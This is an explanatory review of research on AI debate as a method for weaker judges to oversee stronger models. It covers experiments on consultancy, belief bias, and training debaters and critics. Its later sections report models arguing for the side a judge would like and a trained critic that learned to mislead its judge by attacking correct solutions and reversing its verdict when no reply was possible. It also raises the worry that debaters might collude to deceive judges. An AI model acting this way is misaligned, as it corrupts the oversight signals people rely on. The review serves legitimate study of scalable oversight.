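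Alice attacks the second step. She points out that 6² is a multiple of 4 although 6 isn't, which is true. Bob replies that 3 behaves differently. A number that isn't a multiple of 3 is one or two more than a multiple of 3, and its square is always one more than a multiple of 3:

- (3m + 1)² = 3(3m² + 2m) + 1
- (3m + 2)² = 3(3m² + 4m + 1) + 1

A judge who can multiply out brackets can now settle the dispute in a minute, even if they couldn't have found the proof themselves. A judge who can't do algebra has seen the same text but can only try examples, and Alice can always say that the exception is a larger number.

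Many science questions don't offer even this much. If the debaters state different rules about how a molecule reacts, the judge can't calculate which one is right, and needs to know some chemistry or have a trusted source.

### Nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared questions with and without a hidden text. They took 128 questions from each of nine existing tests and gave each question two possible answers, one of them wrong.

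| Family | What the judge lacks | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | An article that the debaters can quote | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation |
| No hidden text | Skill or knowledge | GPQA (graduate-level science); MMLU (school and college subjects); GSM8K (school mathematics, answered in code); PrOntoQA (logic); TruthfulQA (questions that tempt models to repeat falsehoods) |
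| Pictures, visible to all | Skill or knowledge | MMMU (college-level subjects) |

GPQA is used in two kinds of debate experiment, with and without hidden text. In the hidden-text version, the debaters see an expert's explanation of the right answer and can quote it to the judge. This makes the questions much easier to argue about, and the debaters' advantage over the judge then comes from extra information rather than greater scientific ability.

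Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the debater and the consultant in the main comparison. The judges were another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, two weaker models (Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5) and a much weaker one, Gemma 7B. Debates lasted three rounds, and the debaters chose each argument from four drafts. In consultancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro defended the right answer in one session and the wrong answer in another.

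Debate beat consultancy in all three families. Compared with direct judging without the article, its results were mixed.

| Judge | Debate or direct judging, hidden text | Debate or direct judging, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No clear difference | Direct judging better |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
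| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Direct judging better |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with pictures, and on those questions the difference between debate and direct judging was not significant (p = 0.11).

The hidden-text results extend the findings on stories to other material, but every judge did even better when it could read the article. When no text is hidden, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. One of these two judges gained a little from debate, and the other did not clearly gain. A p-value of 0.037 is also weak evidence because the researchers compared four judges.

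### Why the arguments helped so little

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which no text was hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it still chose the wrong answer. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, which gives a list of simple statements such as "Fae is a cat" and asks what follows from them. In 11 of the 12, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information.

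When the honest debater lost a story debate, they had usually missed the best quote. Here, the honest debater often refuted the false answer, as the central claim predicts, and still lost. The 2018 theorem rules this out by assuming a judge who makes no mistakes in the final check.

The 12 failures on TruthfulQA were more varied. In half of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked a reading that suited its answer. In one other case, the judge needed outside information that neither debater could prove.

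A judge who cannot check a false claim can sometimes still catch it by asking for details that the adviser fails to invent. In one consultancy, the adviser said that a program had beaten a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The adviser named a program but no player, then blamed poor records, and the judge rejected its answer.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges were unused to the task, since developers train models to answer questions far more often than to judge debates, and suggested training judges on debates. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters'.

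Cutting the debate from three rounds to one also made no significant difference, nor did limiting the debaters to one draft. The researchers called both results mildly discouraging for debate as a training method.

The central claim got some support from a tournament among five debaters, who each wrote only an opening argument. All five were more persuasive when defending the right answer, especially on questions without a hidden text. But the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could often have answered those questions alone, so it may have favoured the right answer whatever the debaters wrote. Unlike in the story debates, the advantage of the right answer did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive.

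### Letting the models choose an answer

All these debates used assigned roles, whereas the 2018 rules didn't force anyone to lie. Assigned roles test whether a debater who lies can win, but not what would happen if the models argued for the answers they would give on their own.

Kenton and colleagues studied this by reusing their existing sessions. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept the consultancies in which it had defended that answer, which they called open consultancy. In their open debate, one debater defends the model's own answer and the other has to oppose it, so whenever the model is right, the second debater argues for a wrong answer. They did not test a version in which both debaters choose freely, leaving it for later work.

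Consultancy is much harder to beat when the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer to 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with pictures. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 84% on the questions without a hidden text, compared with 50% when the experimenters assign the answers.

On hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On questions with no hidden text, the strongest judge was about equally accurate after either, while weaker judges were more accurate after open consultancy.

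These averages combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, a distinction that matters for supervision. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected the model's wrong answers far more often, but they also rejected more of its right ones.

Suppose a model is right 84% of the time. If a judge accepts 90% of its right answers after a debate and rejects 50% of its wrong ones, the judge is correct on about 84% of questions, the same as a judge who accepts every answer. But only the first judge's verdicts are useful for training the model, because the second judge rewards right and wrong answers equally.

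*Open consultancy*, by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, had proposed using the method differently, by training the consultant to convince the judge and then taking the side it chooses as the answer. If the best argument for the truth is more convincing than the best argument for the falsehood, a consultant trained this way should choose the truth, even if it would rather mislead people.

Roger also described a disadvantage of assigned debate in mathematics. A debater assigned a result to defend has little reason to do a long calculation, because half the time it will support the opponent. But a consultant who can choose which result to defend has every reason to do the calculation first. Roger estimated a 70% chance that trained open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY and a 50% chance that it would on GPQA.

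Khan's example of the square root of 3 was an objection to this proposal. A non-expert judge may find the false argument as convincing as the true one when each appears alone. In a debate, each side can attack the other's argument, which changes how convincing both arguments are.

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues didn't settle the disagreement, because they didn't train the consultant to convince the judge. In a discussion with them, Roger said he wasn't surprised that judges believed mistaken consultants. He regards open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, which can't correct the model when it is wrong.

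### When the debaters get stronger

Engels and colleagues measured how the gap in ability between judge and debaters affects debate, using 13 models from Llama 3.2 3B to a 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o. They used each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, as the measure of its general ability. They then rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater. The judge wins a game if it chooses the right answer; otherwise the debaters win.

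On TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, as on the QuALITY stories, models with higher general ratings were better judges but did not have higher ratings as debaters. On BoolQ, general ability made little difference in either role. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found a small benefit from stronger debaters, mostly on questions with a hidden text.

A flat rating for debaters isn't surprising, because both sides improve together, but it suggests that the size of the gap matters less than the judge's own ability. That fits the 2018 paper's idea that judges need a minimum level of competence, though the experiment did not identify such a level.

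Engels and colleagues also estimated how well debate would work across a gap of 400 rating points. They assumed that developers could bridge the gap in steps, with each trusted model judging a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next judge. They estimated a 51.7% chance of success, which amounts to almost no useful oversight because a judge who guesses in this game has a 50% chance.

That figure is an extrapolation, since the weakest and strongest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart. The experiment also used only 20 questions from each test, and the debaters followed prompts rather than strategies learned in training. Engels and colleagues warned that more advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

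### Newer models on code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports more encouraging results from 2026. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge sees the whole problem, and the researchers can check every answer automatically.

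In these debates, the models choose their own positions. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy of it, the critic, decides whether to agree with the solution, and both then argue for their positions. The judge decides whether the solution is correct. Unlike in the 2018 game, both debaters can win. These debates are compared with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

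The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table show gains in points out of 100.

| Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Task | Debate over open consultancy | Critic's first statement over solution alone |
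|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) |

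The last column is closest to Kenton and colleagues' comparison with direct judging, because its baseline is a judge who has seen no arguments. Three of the five judges gained a lot from the critic, even though no document was hidden from them. This is the best evidence so far that debate can help when the judge lacks skill rather than information.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Reviews of the transcripts suggested that the three successful judges nearly always did their own checking. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. Because the evidence comes from only five pairs of models, these conditions are a plausible explanation that still needs testing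 on others.

Debate's lead over consultancy also depended on the judge's strength. It shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 when the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a copy of the debaters' own model. The judge's score after consultancy rose from 69 to 81, while its score after debate stayed at about 83 or 84. In the three successful pairs, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic, so debate seems to have passed on the critic's skill without adding to it.

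Debate's lead over consultancy also depended on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt for the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved its verdicts after consultancy and cut the lead to 7.3 points. More text from the proposer's side did not help the way a critic did. In the two Qwen pairs, a second independent consultant made no significant difference to one judge and made the other worse.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. The result therefore supports independent criticism more than extended debate. It also provides little evidence about lying, because the wrong solutions were mistakes by models trying to solve the problem.

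A critic can fail in the same way as a weak judge. In a trial debate about a competition problem involving 25 students and some candy, the proposer added the numbers from 0 to 24 and answered 300. The critic confirmed the sum and approved the answer without questioning whether the problem called for that sum, but the official answer was different. In another trial, the final answer was correct but the critic had accepted the key step without proof. The researchers left such problems out of their main experiment because a correct final number doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

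Debate can also expose errors in expert questions and their answer keys, which can make a judge appear to fail. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges wrongly approved solutions far more often than without a debate. The researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints. For 1 to 10 January, that gives ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Their review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

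Zhang and colleagues report tests on even harder questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult part of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. One model challenged another's answer, with no opposing debater. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest. However, the challenger rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model had been told to defend, so it was better at resisting deliberate falsehoods than one would expect from the mixed results alone.

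## Judges who already hold a view

In ordinary use, debate would face judges who already hold firm opinions, for example about vaccines or climate change, and a debater could appeal to those opinions. The experiments with digits and unread stories avoided this problem. Judges had no firm opinion about a digit they couldn't see, and most judges of the story debates started out close to 50% sure.

OpenAI's 2018 paper raised the worry that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that changes the judge's mind. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's argument may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects.

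Belief bias is psychologists' term for judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than by whether its reasoning is valid. For example, "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds acceptable because roses are flowers, but the reasoning is invalid because other things, such as dogs, also need water and aren't flowers.

The paper suggested five remedies:

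- Take a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges.
- Give more weight to better judges. Psychologists had partly predicted people's belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
- Change the judges' instructions or situation. People can score higher on science tests when the instructions direct them to what is known instead of what they believe.
- Find out which questions people can't judge with confidence.
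- Teach people to judge better, or let them practise.

*AI safety via debate* proposed testing the effect of judges' existing views by choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased, then measuring how the bias changes as debates grow from one step to two or three.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) selected its judges from 650 candidates, choosing 34 people with mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics.

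The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking airborne viruses. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and it could cite reference sources.

Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. The first answer serves as direct judging. The consultant defended a wrong answer about half the time. The researchers collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

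| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The difference was 15 points among judges with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was less than five points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

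Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, so the difference comes from how they responded to a single consultant. The session counts imply that when the consultant defended a wrong answer, mainstream judges ended up believing it 71% of the time and sceptics 53%. Chance may explain part of this gap, because a test of whether prior beliefs affected debate's advantage over consultancy was not significant (p = 0.13).

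As in the story debates between people, debate's lead over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one. At those rates, debate would do better than consultancy only if consultants were wrong more than about 30% of the time.

Debate made judges less likely to abandon a correct answer. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence, but only a third of those held with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the high-confidence mistakes, though the difference from debate was not significant.

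Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, but less so after debate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

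The experiment is a weak test of belief bias. Sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges before the debates, so their general outlook had little effect on how they judged specific claims. Debate helped people with strong views on the subject, but those views often did not cause their mistakes.

In the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Rahman and colleagues also had people judge claims about climate change. They reported that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

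### Ten unfamiliar discoveries

The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tied each question more closely to a general belief. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false, and designed the false ones to appeal to people with a particular false belief about the topic.

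For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept that US policy on them in the 1970s was limited to exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn and no hidden text to quote. About half of the human judges started with the false general belief. Each of the 507 participants judged only one question, so nobody could learn from an earlier debate.

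The accuracy of judges who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, but the change was not statistically significant.

The debate group's improvement is less impressive because the group started below 50%, and picking again at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. With roughly 90 judges, the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy result. The evidence is stronger when the researchers include people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. In that larger sample, 61.3% of the verdicts were right.

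The researchers also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. After a debate about US policy, for instance, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges got 58.4% of these questions right, not significantly above 50%.

Some of the study's other results are relevant to the 2018 remedies. A majority vote raised accuracy to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by the judges' confidence raised it to 65.3%. The researchers describe voting as the most successful group method, but the plain majority was only about one point more accurate than the individual verdicts in the larger sample. Accuracy was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards, so discussion didn't help.

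Judges' confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. Judges who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time. A developer who kept only those verdicts would discard nearly three-quarters of all verdicts.

### Models with an assigned belief

The researchers showed the same debates to language models. In one condition, the models judged without instructions about what to believe. In another, the researchers prompted half of the judges with a true general belief and the other half with a false one.

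| Judge | No assigned belief | Half true, half false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |

Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant (p = 0.044), but Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not (p = 0.068). Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, had a statistically significant fall from 72.3% to 47.5%.

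The larger models already knew most of the answers, probably because the facts were in their training data, so debate could add little. The researchers suggested that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief.

Assigned beliefs strongly affected the judges' accuracy. Before the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time when assigned a true belief and 13% when assigned a false one. Debate widened this gap slightly, with accuracy at 93% and 8%, while consultancy narrowed it, with accuracy at 75% and 21%. Debate also reinforced false beliefs in GPT-5.2, lowering its accuracy from 17% to 6%, but corrected some in Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising its accuracy from 4% to 20%.

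Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further from the truth after hearing the case for it, which looks like belief bias. But the prompt told them to answer from the assigned point of view and also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledged that the models may have been balancing these conflicting instructions rather than revising a belief.

Adding more model judges didn't solve the problem. The researchers formed panels of three and seven judges in which either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, making the judges agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

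Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority. When judges in the same kind of panel didn't have to agree, those who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those who alone held the wrong answer. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in the mixed panels of seven. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic profiles, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of profiles helped.

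The researchers suggested that the success of wrong views in the uniform panels could challenge the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The challenge is indirect, because these judges were defending beliefs their prompts had given them and had no reward for catching a lie.

### When the debater believes the answer

Most debate experiments count a debater as dishonest if it defends a wrong answer. But a debater that mistakenly believes the answer is not strictly lying, and may argue for it just as well as an honest opponent argues for the truth. Much of the same team had studied this distinction in the 2025 workshop paper *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*.

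The researchers first measured what four models believed about 300 questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as a choice between breaking the law and breaking a promise. They put each question to each model five times and took the most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same. They acknowledged that this is a fairly weak test of belief.

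The models then debated each other before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with each model arguing both sides of every question. When they defended what they believed, all four had higher Elo ratings in debate and were more persuasive in consultancy. The researchers took this as support for the central claim.

An alternative explanation is that the judge already had opinions. It chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever model was defending that side. The researchers thought the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they did not measure them. If the judge shared most of the debaters' moral views, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief too. The advantage would then come from belief bias and would not show that lying is difficult.

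Another result counts against the central claim. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that a single model had written for opposite sides of a question, and was not told which side that model believed. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, and to find more evidence in them. A judge who rewards well-made arguments might therefore reward insincere ones. The researchers noted that people who lie often tell longer, more elaborate stories, but did not know whether something similar explains the result for language models.

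Before some sessions, the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own and let the model choose which side to argue. The models often chose the judge's side, whereas they rarely argued against their own belief when they knew nothing about the judge.

This matters for the equilibrium claim because the 2018 rules let debaters choose their answers, and the hope is that they will choose true ones. These models often chose what they predicted the judge would like. But they had no training through debate, and the real judge was told to be objective, so the experiment doesn't show that flattery would have won.

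### Replacing human judges with models

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use models instead, as they did in most of the debates on expert questions. Rahman and colleagues tested how well this works by having models judge the same COVID-19 claims as people.

After a debate, GPT-4o's verdicts were right 69.8% of the time on average, and the human judges' were right 70.1% of the time. But the model and the person reached the same verdict only 67.9% of the time. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree 58% of the time, so GPT-4o's mistakes overlapped only partly with people's.

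The researchers also gave GPT-4o profiles copied from the human participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they didn't. Rahman and colleagues saw this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. The higher accuracy also suggests that the profiles did not reproduce human bias, because the people they described were right only about 70% of the time. After debates, the model with profiles agreed with those people no more often than the model without them.

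Model judges are a poor substitute for people in experiments on belief bias. An assigned belief can almost completely determine a model's answers, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4, or make the model more accurate than the person it is supposed to imitate. Models are useful for trying out rules cheaply, but a rule that works with them still needs to be tested with people.

The same problem affects training. In their 2018 paper, OpenAI's researchers expected that people would be unable to judge every debate and that models trained to predict human verdicts would judge most of them. They proposed checking these models by showing people the same debates. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o had not been trained to predict human verdicts, and in about a third of the debates it would have rewarded a different debater from the one the human judge chose.

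## Training models to win debates and training on the verdicts

The 2018 proposal was a training method, but in most experiments with language models, researchers have prompted already trained models to debate and measured how often the judge was right. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) suspected that many AI safety researchers had heard of AI debate without realising that the original idea was about training.

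Training debaters to win might make their judges more accurate. That would not show that the verdicts are a good enough reward to improve a model's own answers, though they were for the network that learned to recognise digits. The answers probably matter more to a developer than the judges' accuracy, because people would mostly use the trained model without a debate.

### Debaters that learn to win

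In Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to train debaters based on Claude 2. The debaters argued over QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote only an opening statement, without seeing the other's. The winning argument received a reward equal to the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the losing argument received a penalty of the same size.

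Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the right answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 new questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Another judge had the same training but never saw the arguments, and its accuracy stayed at about 67%, so better guessing from the questions alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The debaters also became more persuasive, but this did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The accuracy figures pool debaters of different skill levels, so the gain came from training the judge. Anthropic's longer-term plan was to train a judge on questions with known answers, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new kind of question. The update doesn't test whether the judge's skill would carry over to the new kind of question.

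Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found the link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy that Radhakrishnan had looked for. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and their judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Without further training, this judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers. To correct this, the researchers trained it on verdicts that people had given in earlier debates and consultancies about stories, before training the debaters.

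1. The model learns the format by imitating 2,574 speeches from earlier debates, most of them by GPT-4-Turbo and the rest by people.
2. Two copies of the model debate a question for two turns. One copy writes two alternative speeches each time it speaks, and the debate splits into two versions.
3. After two turns there are four versions. The judge reads each one and gives its confidence in the answer that this copy is defending.
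4. A speech from the second turn appears in one version, and its score is the judge's confidence in that version. A speech from the first turn appears in two versions, and its score is the average.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write the better speech in each pair.
6. The improved model debates again to produce more pairs. The researchers then repeat the training on all the pairs, starting from the model that had only learned by imitation.

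The fifth step uses a modified form of direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a model on pairs of responses. The usual method records only which response is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. If c₁ and c₂ are the scores of two speeches, the training aims for this preference for the first:

target preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(c₁ − c₂)))

The model's own preference comes from how its behaviour has changed. Let g be the logarithm of how many times likelier the model has become to write a speech since this stage of training began. Then:

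model's preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(g₁ − g₂)))

Training moves the model's preference towards the target. If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target is 80%, and the model reaches it when the better speech has become about 16 times more likely relative to the worse one. If the scores are 51% and 49%, the target is only 53%, which takes a factor of about 1.3. The model therefore learns most from the speeches that made the most difference to the judge. The debaters' reward never depends on the right answers.

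The fully trained debater beat the version that had only learned by imitation in 82.5% of their debates. On 433 test questions, the judge was about four percentage points more accurate when copies of the fully trained model debated each other (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained the same way became more persuasive too, but their training did not make the judge more accurate.

### Why the debates helped

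Arnesen and colleagues used three forms of consultancy to find out what the opponent contributed to debate. Single consultancy is the usual form. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

The researchers also divided the questions by difficulty, counting a question as easy if the debater, before self-play training, picked the right answer when asked to choose a side to defend. By this measure, 66% of the questions were easy.

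| Format | Judge accuracy, all questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Double consultancy closed seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy therefore came from letting the judge compare a case for each answer, which doesn't require the debaters to respond to each other. Debate led double consultancy by 3.7 points on hard questions and 0.3 on easy ones. Judges also became more accurate on both kinds of question as debaters improved. This is encouraging because debate would be of little use if it helped only with questions the debaters could already answer.

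Judges did equally well when the researchers trained debaters for a single turn, in which neither side could reply to the other. This shows that the two opening statements contained all the evidence this judge could use about a story. It doesn't support the claim that a short debate can settle a much larger argument, because that claim depends on replies that narrow the dispute.

The opponent did seem to matter during training. A one-turn debate and a one-turn double consultancy look identical to the judge, since nobody replies in either, so any difference must come from how the models learned to argue. At the start of training, judges were equally accurate with both. In the second half, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant, though the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant.

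During training, debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. An unsupported claim may be less persuasive when an opponent has quoted good evidence, so debaters have more reason to find their own. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

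This result supports part of the training claim, because self-play improved the debaters without making the judge less accurate. But the debaters were much smaller than the judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about debaters that reason better than their judge.

### Testing the reward before using it

A judge's verdict on an answer can serve as a training label, making a model more or less likely to give similar answers in future. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) measured the quality of these labels on programming problems and grid puzzles. With Qwen3.5-122B as the debaters and Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the labels had the following macro-F1 scores.

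| What the judge saw | Macro-F1 out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence (open consultancy) | 69.2 |
| Solution and the critic's first statement | 84.6 |
| Full debate | 83.3 |

In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, while judges rejected about as many right solutions. Elasky and colleagues considered approving wrong solutions the more important error to reduce. It teaches a model to repeat its mistake, whereas rejecting a right solution only withholds a reward.

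They did not train any model on these labels, and their solutions came from models that had not adapted to the judge. Training shifts a model's behaviour towards solutions the judge approves, so a judge that labels the model's early solutions accurately may mislabel later ones.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) imitates some of this pressure without training. For each question, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge then scored the results. From these scores, the researchers calculated how accurate the model would be if it always drew n solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. The chance of keeping the solution ranked r from the bottom out of N is:

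(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With one draw, each of the 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being selected, but the judge's favourite has an 18% chance with ten draws. Increasing the number of draws, n, therefore shows what happens as a model adapts to the judge.

On programming problems, choosing solutions that the judge favored made the model win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic mostly fixed this, and a rebuttal round raised accuracy further. On formal mathematical proofs, rebuttals lowered accuracy, and letting the proposer reason for longer worked better than adding a critic.

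Choosing the most persuasive critiques made no clear difference compared with using an ordinary prompted critic, which is awkward for a proposal built on self-play. But Arcadia Alignment's main experiment used only 28 questions, and the researchers thought a better critic might matter more on harder questions or against a proposer under more pressure.

### Training on the verdicts

Wells and colleagues used a debate reward to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics. One copy of the model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged it. The proposer's accuracy on new problems fell between those of two other models, one trained with the same judge but no critic and the other trained on the right answers. With a stronger judge, the three methods gave similar results.

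Meanwhile, the critic learned to mislead the judge. It attacked every solution in harsh language, including correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the proposer and then called the solution incorrect in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway. A biased judge can still provide a useful reward because the training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, right solutions still get a higher reward on average. Wells and colleagues attributed the critic's behaviour to the rules, which let the critic speak last and rewarded it only when the judge rejected the solution. They ran each method once, so the differences in accuracy are tentative.

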